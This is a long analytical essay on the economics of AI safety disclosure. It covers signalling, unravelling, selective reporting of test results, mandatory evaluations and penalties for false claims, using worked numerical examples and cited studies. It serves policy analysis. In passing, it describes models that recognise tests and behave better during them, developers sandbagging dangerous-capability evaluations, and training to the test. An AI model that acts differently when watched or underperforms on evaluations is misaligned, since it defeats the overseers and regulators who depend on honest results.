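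The bond must be much larger when flaws rarely come to light. If the hidden-risk developer's chance of exposure is 1%, the bond has to be 10,000, a hundred times what the release is worth. If a sound developer also has a 1% chance of losing its bond by mistake, both types expect to lose the same amount, and no bond, however large, will separate them. This is a serious difficulty for claims about catastrophic risk.

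Bonds also face legal obstacles. Warranties work much like bonds, and Daughety and Reinganum explain in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* why they are poor signals of safety. Most warranties cover only repair or replacement, and when a product injures someone, liability law overrides the contract. A promised payment large enough to signal safety would also typically exceed the expected harm, so courts may refuse to enforce it. A legislature could presumably write an exception for AI bonds, but a developer acting alone could not count on one.

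### What a price can reveal

Daughety and Reinganum mainly study a firm that knows whether its product is safe when its customers do not. The firm can pay an independent party to verify the product's safety, or it can leave customers to infer safety from the price. Whether a safe firm signals with a high price or a low one depends on who pays for accidents. A safer product costs more to make but leads to fewer liability claims. If the firm pays for little of the harm, the extra manufacturing cost exceeds the savings on claims, so the safe firm signals by charging more than it otherwise would.

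In an example with invented numbers, customers buy 10 − p units at price p if they think the product is safe, and 8 − p units if they think it is unsafe. Each safe unit costs 2 to supply and each unsafe unit costs 1.

| | Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe firm, if customers could see safety | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Unsafe firm, if customers could see safety | 4.50 | 3.5 | 12.25 |
| Unsafe firm passing as safe at a price of 6 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
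| Safe firm, signalling by price | 8.33 | 1.67 | 10.6 |
| Unsafe firm copying that signal | 8.33 | 1.67 | 12.25 |

At a price of 6, the unsafe firm would gain by passing itself off as safe. The safe firm has to raise its price to about 8.33, where the unsafe firm earns no more by copying it than by being recognised as unsafe. The higher price works as a signal because the unsafe firm makes a bigger margin on each unit, so it loses more with each sale it gives up.

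The safe firm would earn 16 instead of 10.6 if customers could see that its product was safe, so it will pay up to 5.4 for verification. The unsafe firm will pay nothing, since customers already recognise it from its price. Verification would also lower the price customers pay, but the safe firm ignores their gain. In this example, the firm and its customers together would gain about 12 before the cost of verification. If verification costs between 5.4 and about 12, the safe firm therefore signals by price even though disclosure would be better for them overall.

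If the firm pays for most of the harm, the unsafe product costs more to supply than the safe one, and the safe firm signals its safety with an unusually low price. Customers benefit from the low price, so Daughety and Reinganum conclude that disclosure makes matters worse in this case, because it lets the safe firm raise its price again. If the unsafe product costs enough more to supply, the safe firm's ordinary price is already too low for an unsafe firm to copy, and it needs no special signal.

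In the table, the safe firm earns less than the unsafe one once it has to signal. Daughety and Reinganum point out that a firm expecting this has a reason to make its product less safe. They call the result typical of models in which price signals quality, but suggest it can be reversed, for example if customers eventually learn how safe the product is.

The price of an AI model is probably a poor signal of its safety. Most spending on safety training and testing comes before release and adds little to the cost of each use, although some measures, such as classifiers that screen every conversation, do add to it. In Daughety and Reinganum's model, price carries no information about safety if safe and unsafe units cost the same to supply. AI prices also vary with competition, computing costs and capability, so customers would struggle to tell how much of a price reflects safety. Customers in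 Daughety and Reinganum's model also worry only about harm to themselves, not to third parties.

### Why silence should give a developer away

Disclosure instead lets a safe developer make its point with evidence that it could have withheld but could not have faked, so it does not have to waste money. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that this can lead almost everyone to reveal the truth without being forced to.

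In a simple example, five developers have models with verifiable safety scores of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. Receivers pay a developer an amount equal to its score if it discloses, and the average score of all the silent developers if it doesn't. When all five are silent, each receives 60. The developers with 100 and 80 would get more by disclosing, so they do. The average of those left falls to 40, so the developer with 60 discloses too, and so on down the scale. This process is called *unravelling*.

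| Still silent | Payment for silence | Who publishes if it is free | Who publishes if it costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 | 60 | 100 and 80 | 100 and 80 |
| 60, 40, 20 | 40 | 60 | 60, keeping 45 |
| 40, 20 | 30 | 40 | Nobody, since 40 would keep only 25 |
| 20 | 20 | Nobody has a reason to | |

If publishing is free, only the developer with the lowest score stays silent, and everyone can infer its score from that silence. The receiver only has to assume that a developer with good news would have shared it, and does not need to trust or punish anyone.

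A publishing cost of 15 is enough to stop the process two steps from the bottom. The developers with 40 and 20 both stay silent and receive 30, so the worst developer gains 10 at the expense of the developer with 40. An AI developer that publishes loses more from what competitors might learn than from the work of writing the document, and this loss is hard for outsiders to judge. They can't tell whether a developer is withholding evidence to protect a trade secret or because the evidence is bad.

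### Silence with an innocent explanation

Unravelling depends on receivers knowing that the developer has a result to hide. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when they don't know this, those with poor results can benefit from staying silent. Double the example to ten developers, two with each score, and suppose that only one of each pair has run the tests. The five untested developers have nothing to publish, and their average score is 60. If the tested developers with 40 and 20 also stay silent, receivers can't tell them from the untested ones. The seven silent developers have an average score of about 51, so the tested developer with 40 does better by staying silent, while the one with 60 still does better by publishing.

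Both low scorers benefit from this, and they benefit more when receivers are less certain that tests took place. This uncertainty also gives a developer a reason not to test. Daughety and Reinganum, discussing earlier work, note that when information about quality costs money to acquire, a silent firm may have bad news or may not know its quality.

Leading AI developers can't easily claim to have run no tests at all, because they publish results with nearly every major release. But outsiders don't know whether a developer has run a particular test, such as one measuring how often a model sabotages its colleagues' work, or whether it is withholding the result. The most dangerous capabilities are also the newest, so a developer that says it has no good test for one yet will often be telling the truth. Treating it as if it had failed a test that nobody has invented would be harsh, but always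 accepting this excuse would let developers with bad results use it too.

### Do people treat silence as bad news?

Receivers also have to be suspicious enough of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a laboratory game in which a sender could disclose private information or keep quiet. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended closely on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers trusted silence too much, at least until they got repeated feedback on the results.

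The senders were therefore right to keep quiet. In the example with five developers, suppose receivers pay a silent developer 45 because they don't realize that the good developers have all published. The developers with 40 and 20 then both stay silent, even if publishing is free. Daughety and Reinganum similarly conclude that even a few customers who assume a product is safe unless told otherwise weaken a safe firm's incentive to disclose, while customers who assume the worst strengthen it.

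A player in a laboratory sees the hidden number at the end of a round and can use that feedback to be more suspicious in the next one. Someone who trusts a silent AI developer may find out only years later, or never, what it was keeping quiet about. A regulator with trained staff might do better than an ordinary customer, but I would not expect either to learn much from experience alone.

### Good restaurants that keep quiet

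Real markets can depart from the theory even when disclosure is almost free. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) studied restaurant hygiene in Maricopa County, Arizona, where inspectors make unannounced visits twice a year. From October 2011, inspectors asked the manager before starting whether the restaurant wanted a letter grade from A to D on the county's website. If the manager declined, the site showed "not participating", but the full list of violations and the chart for working out the grade were still one click away.

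Restaurants accepted a grade at only 58% of inspections. Refusal was only a weak sign of poor hygiene, since 49% of the restaurants that declined would have received an A. As one would expect, restaurants with an A disclosed more often than those with a B, and those with a B more often than those with a C or D. But among the A restaurants, the cleanest were less likely to disclose than those that had only just earned the grade. A restaurants with better customer reviews and better past inspections were also less likely to disclose.

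Bederson and colleagues call this *countersignalling*. A restaurant with a good reputation can set itself apart from those eager to be noticed by not showing its grade. They compare it to economics professors who leave "Doctor" and "Professor" out of their voicemail greetings. I find this plausible, though managers had to decide whether to show their grade before they knew it, and some of the silence must have come from busy employees who could not find the manager. The researchers found that other explanations accounted for part of the variation, but the pattern among the A restaurants remained.

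Whatever their reasons, good restaurants that stay silent make it safer for bad ones to do the same. Something similar could happen with AI. Anthropic, for example, did not submit a report to the 2025 transparency index, yet it publishes long risk reports. A receiver that treated every missing document as an admission of guilt would often be wrong, and one that learned this might become too relaxed about developers with something to hide.

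### Publishing the best of five tests

So far each developer has had one score. A real developer can run many tests, or the same test many times, and publish only the results it likes. Together, those results can be misleading even if each one is genuine.

In the running example, suppose a sound model passes a safety test 90% of the time and a hidden-risk model passes it 30% of the time. If every developer runs the test once, 63 sound developers and 9 hidden-risk ones pass. Hidden-risk developers are 12.5% of those who pass, so the receiver can approve them all. If every developer runs the test five times and publishes the best result, practically all 70 sound developers pass, and so do about 25 of the 30 hidden-risk ones. The hidden-risk share is then 26%, and the receiver should refuse. If it doesn't know about the extra runs, it will approve them all, gaining 70 from the sound developers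 and losing 100 from the hidden-risk ones.

Selective reporting of test results seems to me one of the most serious obstacles to voluntary disclosure in AI. Tests of language models are easy to repeat and sensitive to small design choices, and companies seldom describe their methods fully enough for readers to work out how many versions they tried. Announcing tests in advance would help, but outsiders would still have to trust that the developer had not already tried them in private.

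### Buyers who are not the ones at risk

Unravelling also requires receivers who will pay more for better news. In the example with five developers, buyers pay one unit per point of safety. Suppose instead that the score measures safety for strangers, and that buyers pay only 0.3 units per point. If all five developers stay silent, each receives 18 units. The developer with a score of 100 would receive 30 if it published, but if publishing costs 15, it would keep only 15. It therefore stays silent, and so do the other four.

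This applies to the risks that worry people most. A company buying an AI model for its customer service desk has good reason to ask how often the model insults customers, but much less reason to pay extra for evidence that it won't help a stranger make a biological weapon. A regulator that counts harm to everyone would raise the value of a point of safety back to one, but only if its decision affects the developer's profits. That leads towards compulsory disclosure, which has its own problems.

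### What AI vendors tell public bodies

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on what AI sellers disclose when a customer asks. It examines the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions about how a system works, what data went into it and how well it performs. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public-sector organisations (separate from the research centre GovAI), invites vendors to fill it in. The researchers scored the answers in 39 completed FactSheets from 1 to 3 for how much they disclosed, and interviewed 19 people who had written or used FactSheets.

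Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score on intended use and its limits. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one of the FactSheets gave no performance results. Eighteen of those mentioned a way of measuring performance but gave no numbers, so a reader can't tell whether the vendor ever took the measurement, which is the situation Dye described. None of the vendors that did report results had used a publicly available dataset, so nobody could compare one product with another.

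According to the theory of unravelling, leaving "performance" blank should have seriously harmed a vendor. The interviews suggest several reasons why it did not. Vendors worried that competitors would read their answers, since public-records laws can force agencies to release what vendors send them. One vendor called its methods "our edge". Many vendors built on models made by companies such as OpenAI and could not describe training data they had never seen. Others treated the form mainly as advertising, which is understandable because the coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry.

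Some customers did not press for more detail, either. One city official wanted to know how a product solved the problem and did not care about the programming. Both vendors and officials acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed technical answers. The coalition's own review checked mainly whether a vendor had completed the form, rather than whether the answers were accurate, so a vendor risked little by answering every question vaguely.

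This is a small sample of products such as chatbots and permit-checking tools, and Kuehnert and colleagues measured how informative the answers were, not whether they were true. They also defend the FactSheet as a way to start a conversation, since an agency can follow up an uninformative answer with better questions. One vendor said that sharing more with state and local governments had brought better opportunities. But if the useful disclosure happens in private follow-up, other customers and the public do not benefit from it. Developers of the most advanced models have more to disclose than these vendors and more people asking them to disclose it, but they share the vendors' worry about competitors.

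### When a developer says that AI is dangerous

The developers discussed so far want to seem safe, but a developer may also want others to believe in a danger, particularly if this might lead a competitor to slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) considers two rival labs that each have a private system for detecting risks. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its warning evidence to the other.

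A lab can also use a warning to trick its rival into stopping work. Suppose that a real danger exists 10% of the time, that a lab with real evidence always warns its rival, and that a lab without it exaggerates a warning 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a warning is genuine is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or 27%. A rival that will stop work only if it thinks danger is more likely than not will carry on. To stop, it would need to believe that labs without real evidence issue warnings less than about 11% of the time.

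The paper finds that labs that fear losing their place in the race set their thresholds for acting too high, so even compelling warnings fail to produce a joint response. Labs can also undermine trust in whatever they share if they cherry-pick their worst results, rather than their best, to make a warning sound more severe. An honest lab then has the same difficulty as a sound developer in the running example, because others can't tell its warning from an exaggerated one.

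More openness between rivals does not always help. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, cites another model of an AI race, in which firms can stop before a disaster but are unsure whether their rival is rational enough to do the same. If a firm can quickly detect that its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first. So when trust is moderate, better monitoring can eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms would have stopped at once, and only even faster monitoring restores it. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.

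*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify the evidence itself. This is a problem for warnings about AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic redacted details from METR's report, partly to keep rivals from going faster, and those are the details a sceptical rival would want to check.

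## Does forcing developers to publish evaluations help or harm?

A developer can withhold bad test results as long as outsiders think it might have an innocent reason for not publishing them. A law that makes every developer publish its safety evaluations removes that option. Similarly, before the US Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 took effect, many makers of fattier salad dressings did not state the fat content, and shoppers could not tell which of these dressings were the fattiest. Once the law required labels, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly, according to Dranove and Jin's review *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010).

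A law can also make results comparable. AI developers mostly choose their own tests, so customers can rarely compare two models. *Test Design*, an economic analysis of certification, finds that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. A regulator can instead set the test, the conditions and the format of the results.

The third argument concerns people who bear a risk without buying anything. Customers pay little for evidence about the safety of strangers, so developers have little reason to publish it. Pollution poses the same problem, and a 1986 law requires American factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. In India, a project rated the largest pulp and paper plants on their environmental record. Dranove and Jin report that only the dirty plants then cut their pollution, and that plants in wealthier communities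 responded more. This suggests that publicity works partly through neighbours with some influence. The potential victims of an engineered virus have no such influence over an AI developer, so published results about catastrophic risks would have to work mainly through governments, insurers and the press.

Arguments like these were influential in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. They recommended requiring developers to publish information, protecting whistleblowers, and having independent parties check developers' safety claims.

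Publishing costs money, though, and a mandate can make developers spend more than the information is worth. Take the two developers with safety scores of 40 and 20 that each received 30 when publishing cost 15 and both stayed silent. If a law makes both publish, buyers pay one 40 and the other 20. The total is still 60, and the developers have spent 30 to move 10 from one to the other. Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982 that compulsory disclosure is wasteful when cost is the only reason for silence. The 30 is well spent only if somebody acts on the results, for example if a regulator keeps the worse model off the market or its developer fixes it.

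### Developers may test less

A law can only make developers publish results they have, so a developer may prefer not to test. Suppose buyers pay 100 for a model they believe is sound, nothing for one they believe is risky, and 70 for an untested one, because 70 in 100 developers have sound models. A test costs 5 and is always accurate.

If disclosure is voluntary and buyers assume that silent developers are hiding bad results, those developers earn nothing. A developer that tests has a 70% chance of earning 100, so it earns 65 on average after paying 5 for the test. Every developer therefore tests, and the 70 sound ones publish their results.

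Now suppose a law requires developers to publish every result they have, and buyers trust the law to work. When a developer says "not tested", buyers believe it and pay 70. A developer that tests still gets only 65, so no developer tests.

| Rule | Average earnings with a test | Earnings without a test | What buyers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure, with suspicion of silence | 65 | 0 | Which 70 models are sound |
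| Compulsory disclosure, voluntary testing | 65 | 70 | Nothing |
| Compulsory testing and disclosure | 65 | Not allowed | Which 70 models are sound |

In Matthews and Postlewaite's model (*Quality Testing and Disclosure*, 1985), a seller fails to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory, an effect they called paradoxical. The economist Joseph Farrell similarly observed in 1986 that firms have more reason to look for information when they do not have to disclose it.

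The example is extreme because every developer faces the same cost. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) lets the cost of testing vary between firms. Suppose a test costs 5 for 50 of the developers and 40 for the other 50. Under voluntary disclosure, only the first 50 run the test. Of these, 35 publish good results and 15 stay silent about bad ones. Buyers cannot tell the 65 silent developers apart. Because 35 of the 65 are sound, buyers pay each about 54.

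A developer that tests its model expects 70 from the chance of a good result and about 16 from the chance of a bad result that it hides. If the test is cheap, this leaves 81 after paying for it, compared with 54 without testing. If the test costs 40, only 46 is left, so the developer does not test. Voluntary disclosure encourages testing in two ways. A developer can hide a bad result among the untested models, and untested models sell for less than they would if nobody hid results, which makes skipping the test less attractive.

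But buyers pay 54 for each of the 15 models that developers know to be risky, and they pay too little for the 50 that really are untested. A mandate would correct both errors, but developers would test less. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society, and they could not find a simple condition that determines which one is.

Liability can make it less important whether disclosure is compulsory or voluntary. Polinsky and Shavell show that the two have the same effect if a firm pays for all the harm its product does. Customers then don't need to know the risk, because they can expect full compensation and the price already reflects what the firm knows. This result is of little help with AI catastrophes, since the damage could exceed everything the developer owns and victims who die cannot collect compensation.

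Less testing is sometimes better. In the first example, the developers together spend 500 on tests, but buyers pay the same 7,000 whether or not anyone tests. If the results only change who gets the money, the 500 is wasted. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure encourages people to gather too much information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. Shavell distinguished information that only predicts a product's value from information that can raise it. Safety tests can raise a product's value because a developer that finds a flaw can try to fix it, so losing a safety test is more serious than losing a test that only sorts good products from bad.

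A mandate discourages testing most where people already assume that models are safe. In the running example, where 30% of developers are hidden-risk, the regulator refuses any model it knows nothing about. "Not tested" then earns 0 instead of 70, so developers test even under a mandate. If only 10% are hidden-risk, the regulator approves untested models. A developer then gets 100 for sure without a test, compared with an average of 90 − 5 = 85 with one, so it does better by not testing.

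### Making developers test

The last row of the table shows the obvious remedy, which is for the law to compel the test as well as its publication. A developer then cannot earn 70 by staying ignorant, and buyers learn which models are sound. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a mandate would be desirable if governments could perfectly control how much firms investigate.

Governments can't require every useful test, because they don't know everything worth investigating. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers must test for fire resistance over 30 minutes, but don't have to find out whether the smoke is toxic. An AI law could similarly require developers to test whether a model can help make biological weapons, but omit a danger that nobody has thought of.

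A mandate to publish evaluations is more likely to discourage optional searches for problems than basic testing, which developers need in order to know whether their models work. Anthropic found its misbehaving models in 2026 by searching old transcripts. A company that had to publish everything such a search turned up might search less. A narrow mandate would avoid some of this effect by requiring a core set of tests and leaving developers more freedom over exploratory work, with a separate duty to report serious incidents.

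Developers also tend to have some idea of what a test will find. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, which studies owners deciding whether to investigate an asset before selling it, shows that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome when owners already know more than buyers. A developer that suspects its model will do badly has the most to gain from not testing it. If buyers realise this, they will pay less than 70 for an untested model, which gives more confident developers a reason to test.

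The same conflict arises in drug trials. In 2004 Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial linked long-term use to heart attacks and strokes, and it later emerged that Merck had failed to warn of the dangers earlier. A 2007 law made companies post basic trial results. Dahm, González and Porteiro studied how strictly a regulator should enforce such a law when firms can still hide bad results (*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, 2017). They found that stricter enforcement leads firms to hide less but also to investigate less.

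One reason is that a firm expects a fine if it hides bad news. The other is that when an inspector looks for hidden results and finds none, the public thinks more highly of a firm that has published nothing, so the firm gains less from testing and publishing good news. In the model, this second effect can be strong enough that more inspection makes society worse off even when inspection is free. For AI, this suggests combining inspections with compulsory tests rather than tolerating concealment, so that a developer cannot benefit from a clean inspection by having no results to find.

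### Training to the test

A developer can also respond to a compulsory test by improving its score without making its model safer. It might train the model on questions like those in the test, or on the questions themselves.

In the running example, suppose sound models pass a test 95% of the time and hidden-risk models pass 50% of the time. Of 100 developers, 66.5 with sound models and 15 with hidden-risk models pass on average. A pass therefore lowers the chance of hidden risk from 0.30 to 0.18. This is below the receiver's limit of 0.20, so the receiver approves every model that passes and gains 66.5 − 4 × 15 = 6.5 per 100 developers.

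If hidden-risk developers train to the test and raise their pass rate to 90%, 27 hidden-risk models pass along with the 66.5 sound ones, and a pass lowers the chance of hidden risk only to 0.29. A receiver who foresees this refuses everyone, so sound developers lose approval because of others' gaming. A receiver who does not foresee it approves every model that passes and loses 108 − 66.5 = 41.5 per 100 developers, or 0.415 on average, which is worse than ignoring the test. Even a little gaming would make this test useless, since the receiver stops gaining once hidden-risk models pass more than about 55% of the time.

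A regulator can partly protect itself against manipulated tests by setting the pass mark above the standard it wants met. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) worked out the best test for someone relying on the result when the party being tested can secretly manipulate the test's inputs. Their main example is car emissions, where manufacturers installed software that reduced emissions during tests but not on the road.

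Suppose models have true safety scores between 0 and 100, and the regulator wants to approve those with at least 40. Approval is worth 100 to a developer, and faking costs it 5 for each point added. If the pass mark is 40, a developer whose model scores 21 can fake 19 points for 95 and still come out ahead. If the pass mark is 60, a developer whose model scores 39 would have to spend 105, so it gives up. Developers whose models score between 40 and 59 would spend at most 100, so they fake their way to 60. The regulator therefore approves exactly the models with true scores of at least 40, even though many developers have cheated.

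Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification, because it helps acceptable models get approved without helping the others. But developers who only just meet the real standard gain nothing, since one whose model has a true score of 40 has to spend 100 to win an approval worth 100.

This method works less well when faking costs little. At 1.25 per point, the regulator would need a pass mark of 120 on a scale that ends at 100. The best it can do is set the mark at 100 and sometimes approve models that fall short, so that their developers have no reason to fake a higher score. For example, a developer with a score of 36 could fake a score of 100 at a cost of 80, which would leave it 20 from an approval worth 100. If an honest result gives it a 20% chance of approval, it gains nothing by faking.

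If developers lose nothing by faking evaluation results, the regulator learns nothing useful from those results unless it can detect the faking. A regulator that can detect faking can mark down a result in proportion to how much the developer manipulated it, which gives developers a further reason not to manipulate results.

AI developers could easily fake evaluation results. Training on leaked test questions costs little compared with building a model, and developers disclose too little about their training data for outsiders to spot it. Tests of dangerous abilities are even easier to fake, because the developer wants a low score and can get one by making little effort to draw out the model's abilities. Models that recognise tests may also behave better during them, as the software in some diesel cars did during emissions tests, even if the developer never instructed them to. A mandate makes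 these problems worse if it names one public test and keeps it for years. It does less damage if someone other than the developer holds the questions and replaces them often.

### Who should see the results

Publishing a detailed evaluation can help attackers and rivals. If a developer reports which questions about biological weapons its model answers well, or which tricks get past its safeguards, an attacker can use the report as a guide. Rivals can use it to copy methods that work.

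Instead of publishing its evaluations, a developer could report them confidentially to a regulator, which could see the dangerous details and decide whether to allow a release. This may also discourage testing less, because buyers cannot punish a developer for bad results they never see. But customers and independent researchers would not see the results, so they could not notice problems the regulator missed. They would have to trust that it has enough skilled staff and is willing to act.

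*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes a tiered system. Developers would give full methods and results to approved government bodies and publish at least a minimum, such as whether a model had crossed a set threshold of dangerous ability. This seems the best available option, though somebody must still decide what the public version includes. Anthropic's public report of August 2026, for example, left out a doubt that the private version contained. A tiered law should therefore let the regulator correct a public summary that gives a different impression from the full report. Developers could also publish some withheld details later, for instance after fixing a weakness in a safeguard.

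### What happened in other industries

The best-known evidence that compulsory disclosure improves safety comes from restaurants. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% after Los Angeles County began making restaurants post hygiene grades in 1998. Dranove and Jin explain that this was largely because restaurants and people cooking at home became more careful, rather than because diners switched to cleaner restaurants. But a 2019 re-analysis by Daniel Ho and colleagues disputed the result, because a large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before grading began, and illness would therefore have appeared to fall afterwards whatever restaurants did.

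A 1996 change in federal law required water suppliers to disclose contaminant levels, and required the larger ones to mail reports to their customers. Bennear and Olmstead (2007) found that in Massachusetts the mailed reports cut the larger suppliers' total violations by 30–44%, and the more severe health violations by 40–57%. Most people cannot switch to another water company, so the reports probably worked through embarrassment and public pressure. This suggests that publishing evaluations could also help with AI risks to people who are not the developer's customers.

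Hospital report cards show that mandatory disclosure can do harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery by hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, but imperfectly, so a hospital could improve its figures by turning away the riskiest cases. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) found that providers did become more selective, though patients were also better matched to hospitals. They concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run, and that outcomes worsened especially for sicker patients.

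Nursing homes responded similarly to a programme that published ratings of them. The programme collected data on many aspects of care but published only some of them. Lu (2009) found that the published aspects did not improve significantly and the unpublished ones got worse, and saw no sign that homes had put more resources into care. Chen (2008) found a more favourable result for the same programme, with lower-quality homes improving relative to better ones.

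Published figures can also be too noisy to be useful. When the US Medicare programme compared hospitals' death rates, it could identify only 3% of hospitals as clearly better or worse than the rest because deaths were too rare, and serious AI failures are rarer still. Different ways of adjusting for patients' health also produced markedly different rankings, so a law that requires a common format can make results look more comparable than they are.

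AI evaluations probably resemble the hospital report cards more than the restaurant grades. Restaurant inspectors arrive unannounced and do the testing themselves, while AI developers usually run their own tests and choose the conditions. A developer could therefore improve its figures by testing on easier cases, much as hospitals did by treating healthier patients. Outsiders could also count deaths at hospitals, but they have no comparable outcome to count for most AI developers.

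### Can people use what developers publish?

Forcing developers to publish evaluations is useful only if the people who receive the information can act on it. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues tested this with 330 people. Participants made 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. For each decision, they could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad.

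Some participants saw nothing about the systems' quality. Others saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the bad ones. Seeing the score did not change how often people used AI, but it helped them choose better systems. With three bad systems, participants who saw the score earned about 36 more coins per task, out of a possible 300, than those who did not. The gain was about 24 coins with six bad systems, and with nine it was only 8 and could have been chance.

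This is expected from the numbers in the gamed test. When nine of the ten systems were bad, three of the four with high accuracy scores were bad too, so even a careful reader would usually have picked a bad one.

A last group faced nine bad systems but saw enough information to identify the good one with certainty. They did much better, earning about 91 more coins per task than people with no information. But even with full disclosure, they did not make the best use of AI, using it for only 58% of decisions. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons.

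The experiment tested only how buyers respond to honest information. No participant played a developer who could skip a test or train a model to pass it, so the results don't show how a mandate would change what developers produce.

### A different kind of backfiring

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled a company that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. They found that a weak safety standard can make the final product less safe if it applies only to the specialist. This result concerns minimum safety standards, so it does not directly count against mandatory disclosure.

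For example, suppose each point of safety in the final product brings in revenue of 2, which the two companies split equally, and adding safety costs each company the square of the points it adds. Without a standard, each adds 0.5 points, so the product has a safety level of 1 and each company makes a profit of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.9, the general-purpose developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to add all 0.9 points. The specialist still makes a profit, because it receives 0.9 and spends 0.81. The developer receives 0.9 and spends nothing, so its profit rises from 0.75 to 0.9, while the product's safety level falls from 1 to 0.9.

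The developer can cut its effort here because the law guarantees that somebody else will meet the standard. A duty to publish results doesn't guarantee that, so this finding is not an argument against such a duty. Laufer and colleagues also found that suitable standards for both companies can improve safety and leave both better off.

### What a mandate should cover

A mandate should require results for a model with and without its safeguards. Suppose two models each give useful answers to 2% of dangerous biology questions in normal use. With their safeguards removed, one answers 5% and the other 80%. A report on normal use alone would make them look equally safe, but the second would be far more dangerous if a user got past its safeguards or a thief stole the model.

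Results from tests run without safeguards can also mislead, because they show what a model could do rather than what an ordinary user can get from it. Bowen and colleagues explain what each of the four possible combinations implies.

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What follows for release |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous abilities found | Refuses dangerous requests | Probably safe, even if anyone can download the model |
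| No dangerous abilities found | Often complies | May be safe, but later, more capable models will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous abilities | Refuses dangerous requests | May be safe through a controlled service, but not as a download |
| Dangerous abilities | Often complies | Needs stronger safeguards first |

Bowen and colleagues surveyed developers' reports in early 2025 and found that few covered models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had published detailed comparisons for its o1 model. Anthropic had tested for dangerous abilities with a version that rarely refused requests, but did not report results with safeguards. Google had reported only on the finished version of Gemini 1.5, although it let customers retrain that model in ways that could easily remove the safeguards. Meta said it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious users could do with Llama 3.1,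 but did not say which version it had tested.

A law would need to define "without safeguards" carefully. Developers often train a model to be capable and to refuse dangerous requests at the same time, so they may have to build a separate version that refuses nothing. If that version still refuses some questions, it will seem less capable than it is, and the developer has an incentive to let that happen. Testers also cannot be sure that they have found everything a model can do, or every way around its safeguards, so tests with and without safeguards both show only the minimum danger.

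The law should also require developers to register each compulsory test before running it and to report every run, including the failures. Drug-trial registries work similarly, and Dahm and colleagues note that they let outsiders see whether a firm has decided to investigate. A registry would make it harder for a developer to run a test five times and publish only the best result, or to hide a failure by pretending the test never took place. For risks outside the compulsory list, a developer should have to state whether it has tested for them, so that readers do not mistake a gap in the report for a clean result.

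## How do penalties for false claims change what developers say?

A registry shows which tests a developer ran, but developers also make many claims that no compulsory test covers. A law can penalise developers when those claims are false. In the running example, suppose a hidden-risk developer that calls its model safe has to pay a penalty F with probability p. The expected penalty for the lie is then pF. Assume for now that courts never penalise a true claim by mistake.

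Without a penalty, all 30 hidden-risk developers lied and the receiver refused all 100 developers. Now let the expected penalty be 50. If all 30 still lied, the receiver would still refuse everyone and each liar would lose 50 for nothing, so some would stop. If only a few lied, the receiver would approve every claim and each liar would gain 100 − 50 = 50, so others would join them. The number of liars settles at the point where the receiver does equally well by approving or refusing, which is when 20% of the developers that call their models safe are hidden-risk. If a is the share of hidden-risk developers that lie,

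0.3a / (0.3a + 0.7) = 0.2, which gives a = 0.14/0.24 ≈ 0.58.

On average, then, 17.5 of the 30 lie. Lying must also earn these developers the same as admitting the problem, which earns nothing. If the receiver approves a share s of "safe" claims, a lie earns 100s − 50 on average, which is zero when s is one half. More generally, s = pF/B for any expected penalty pF below B = 100. In a market with many customers, the result is the same if half of them buy, so the receiver does not have to decide at random.

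| Expected penalty | Hidden-risk developers that lie | "Safe" claims approved | Hidden-risk models approved, per 100 developers | Receiver's gain, per 100 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 17.5 | 20% | 3.5 | 0 |
| 50 | 17.5 | 50% | 8.75 | 0 |
| 90 | 17.5 | 90% | 15.75 | 0 |
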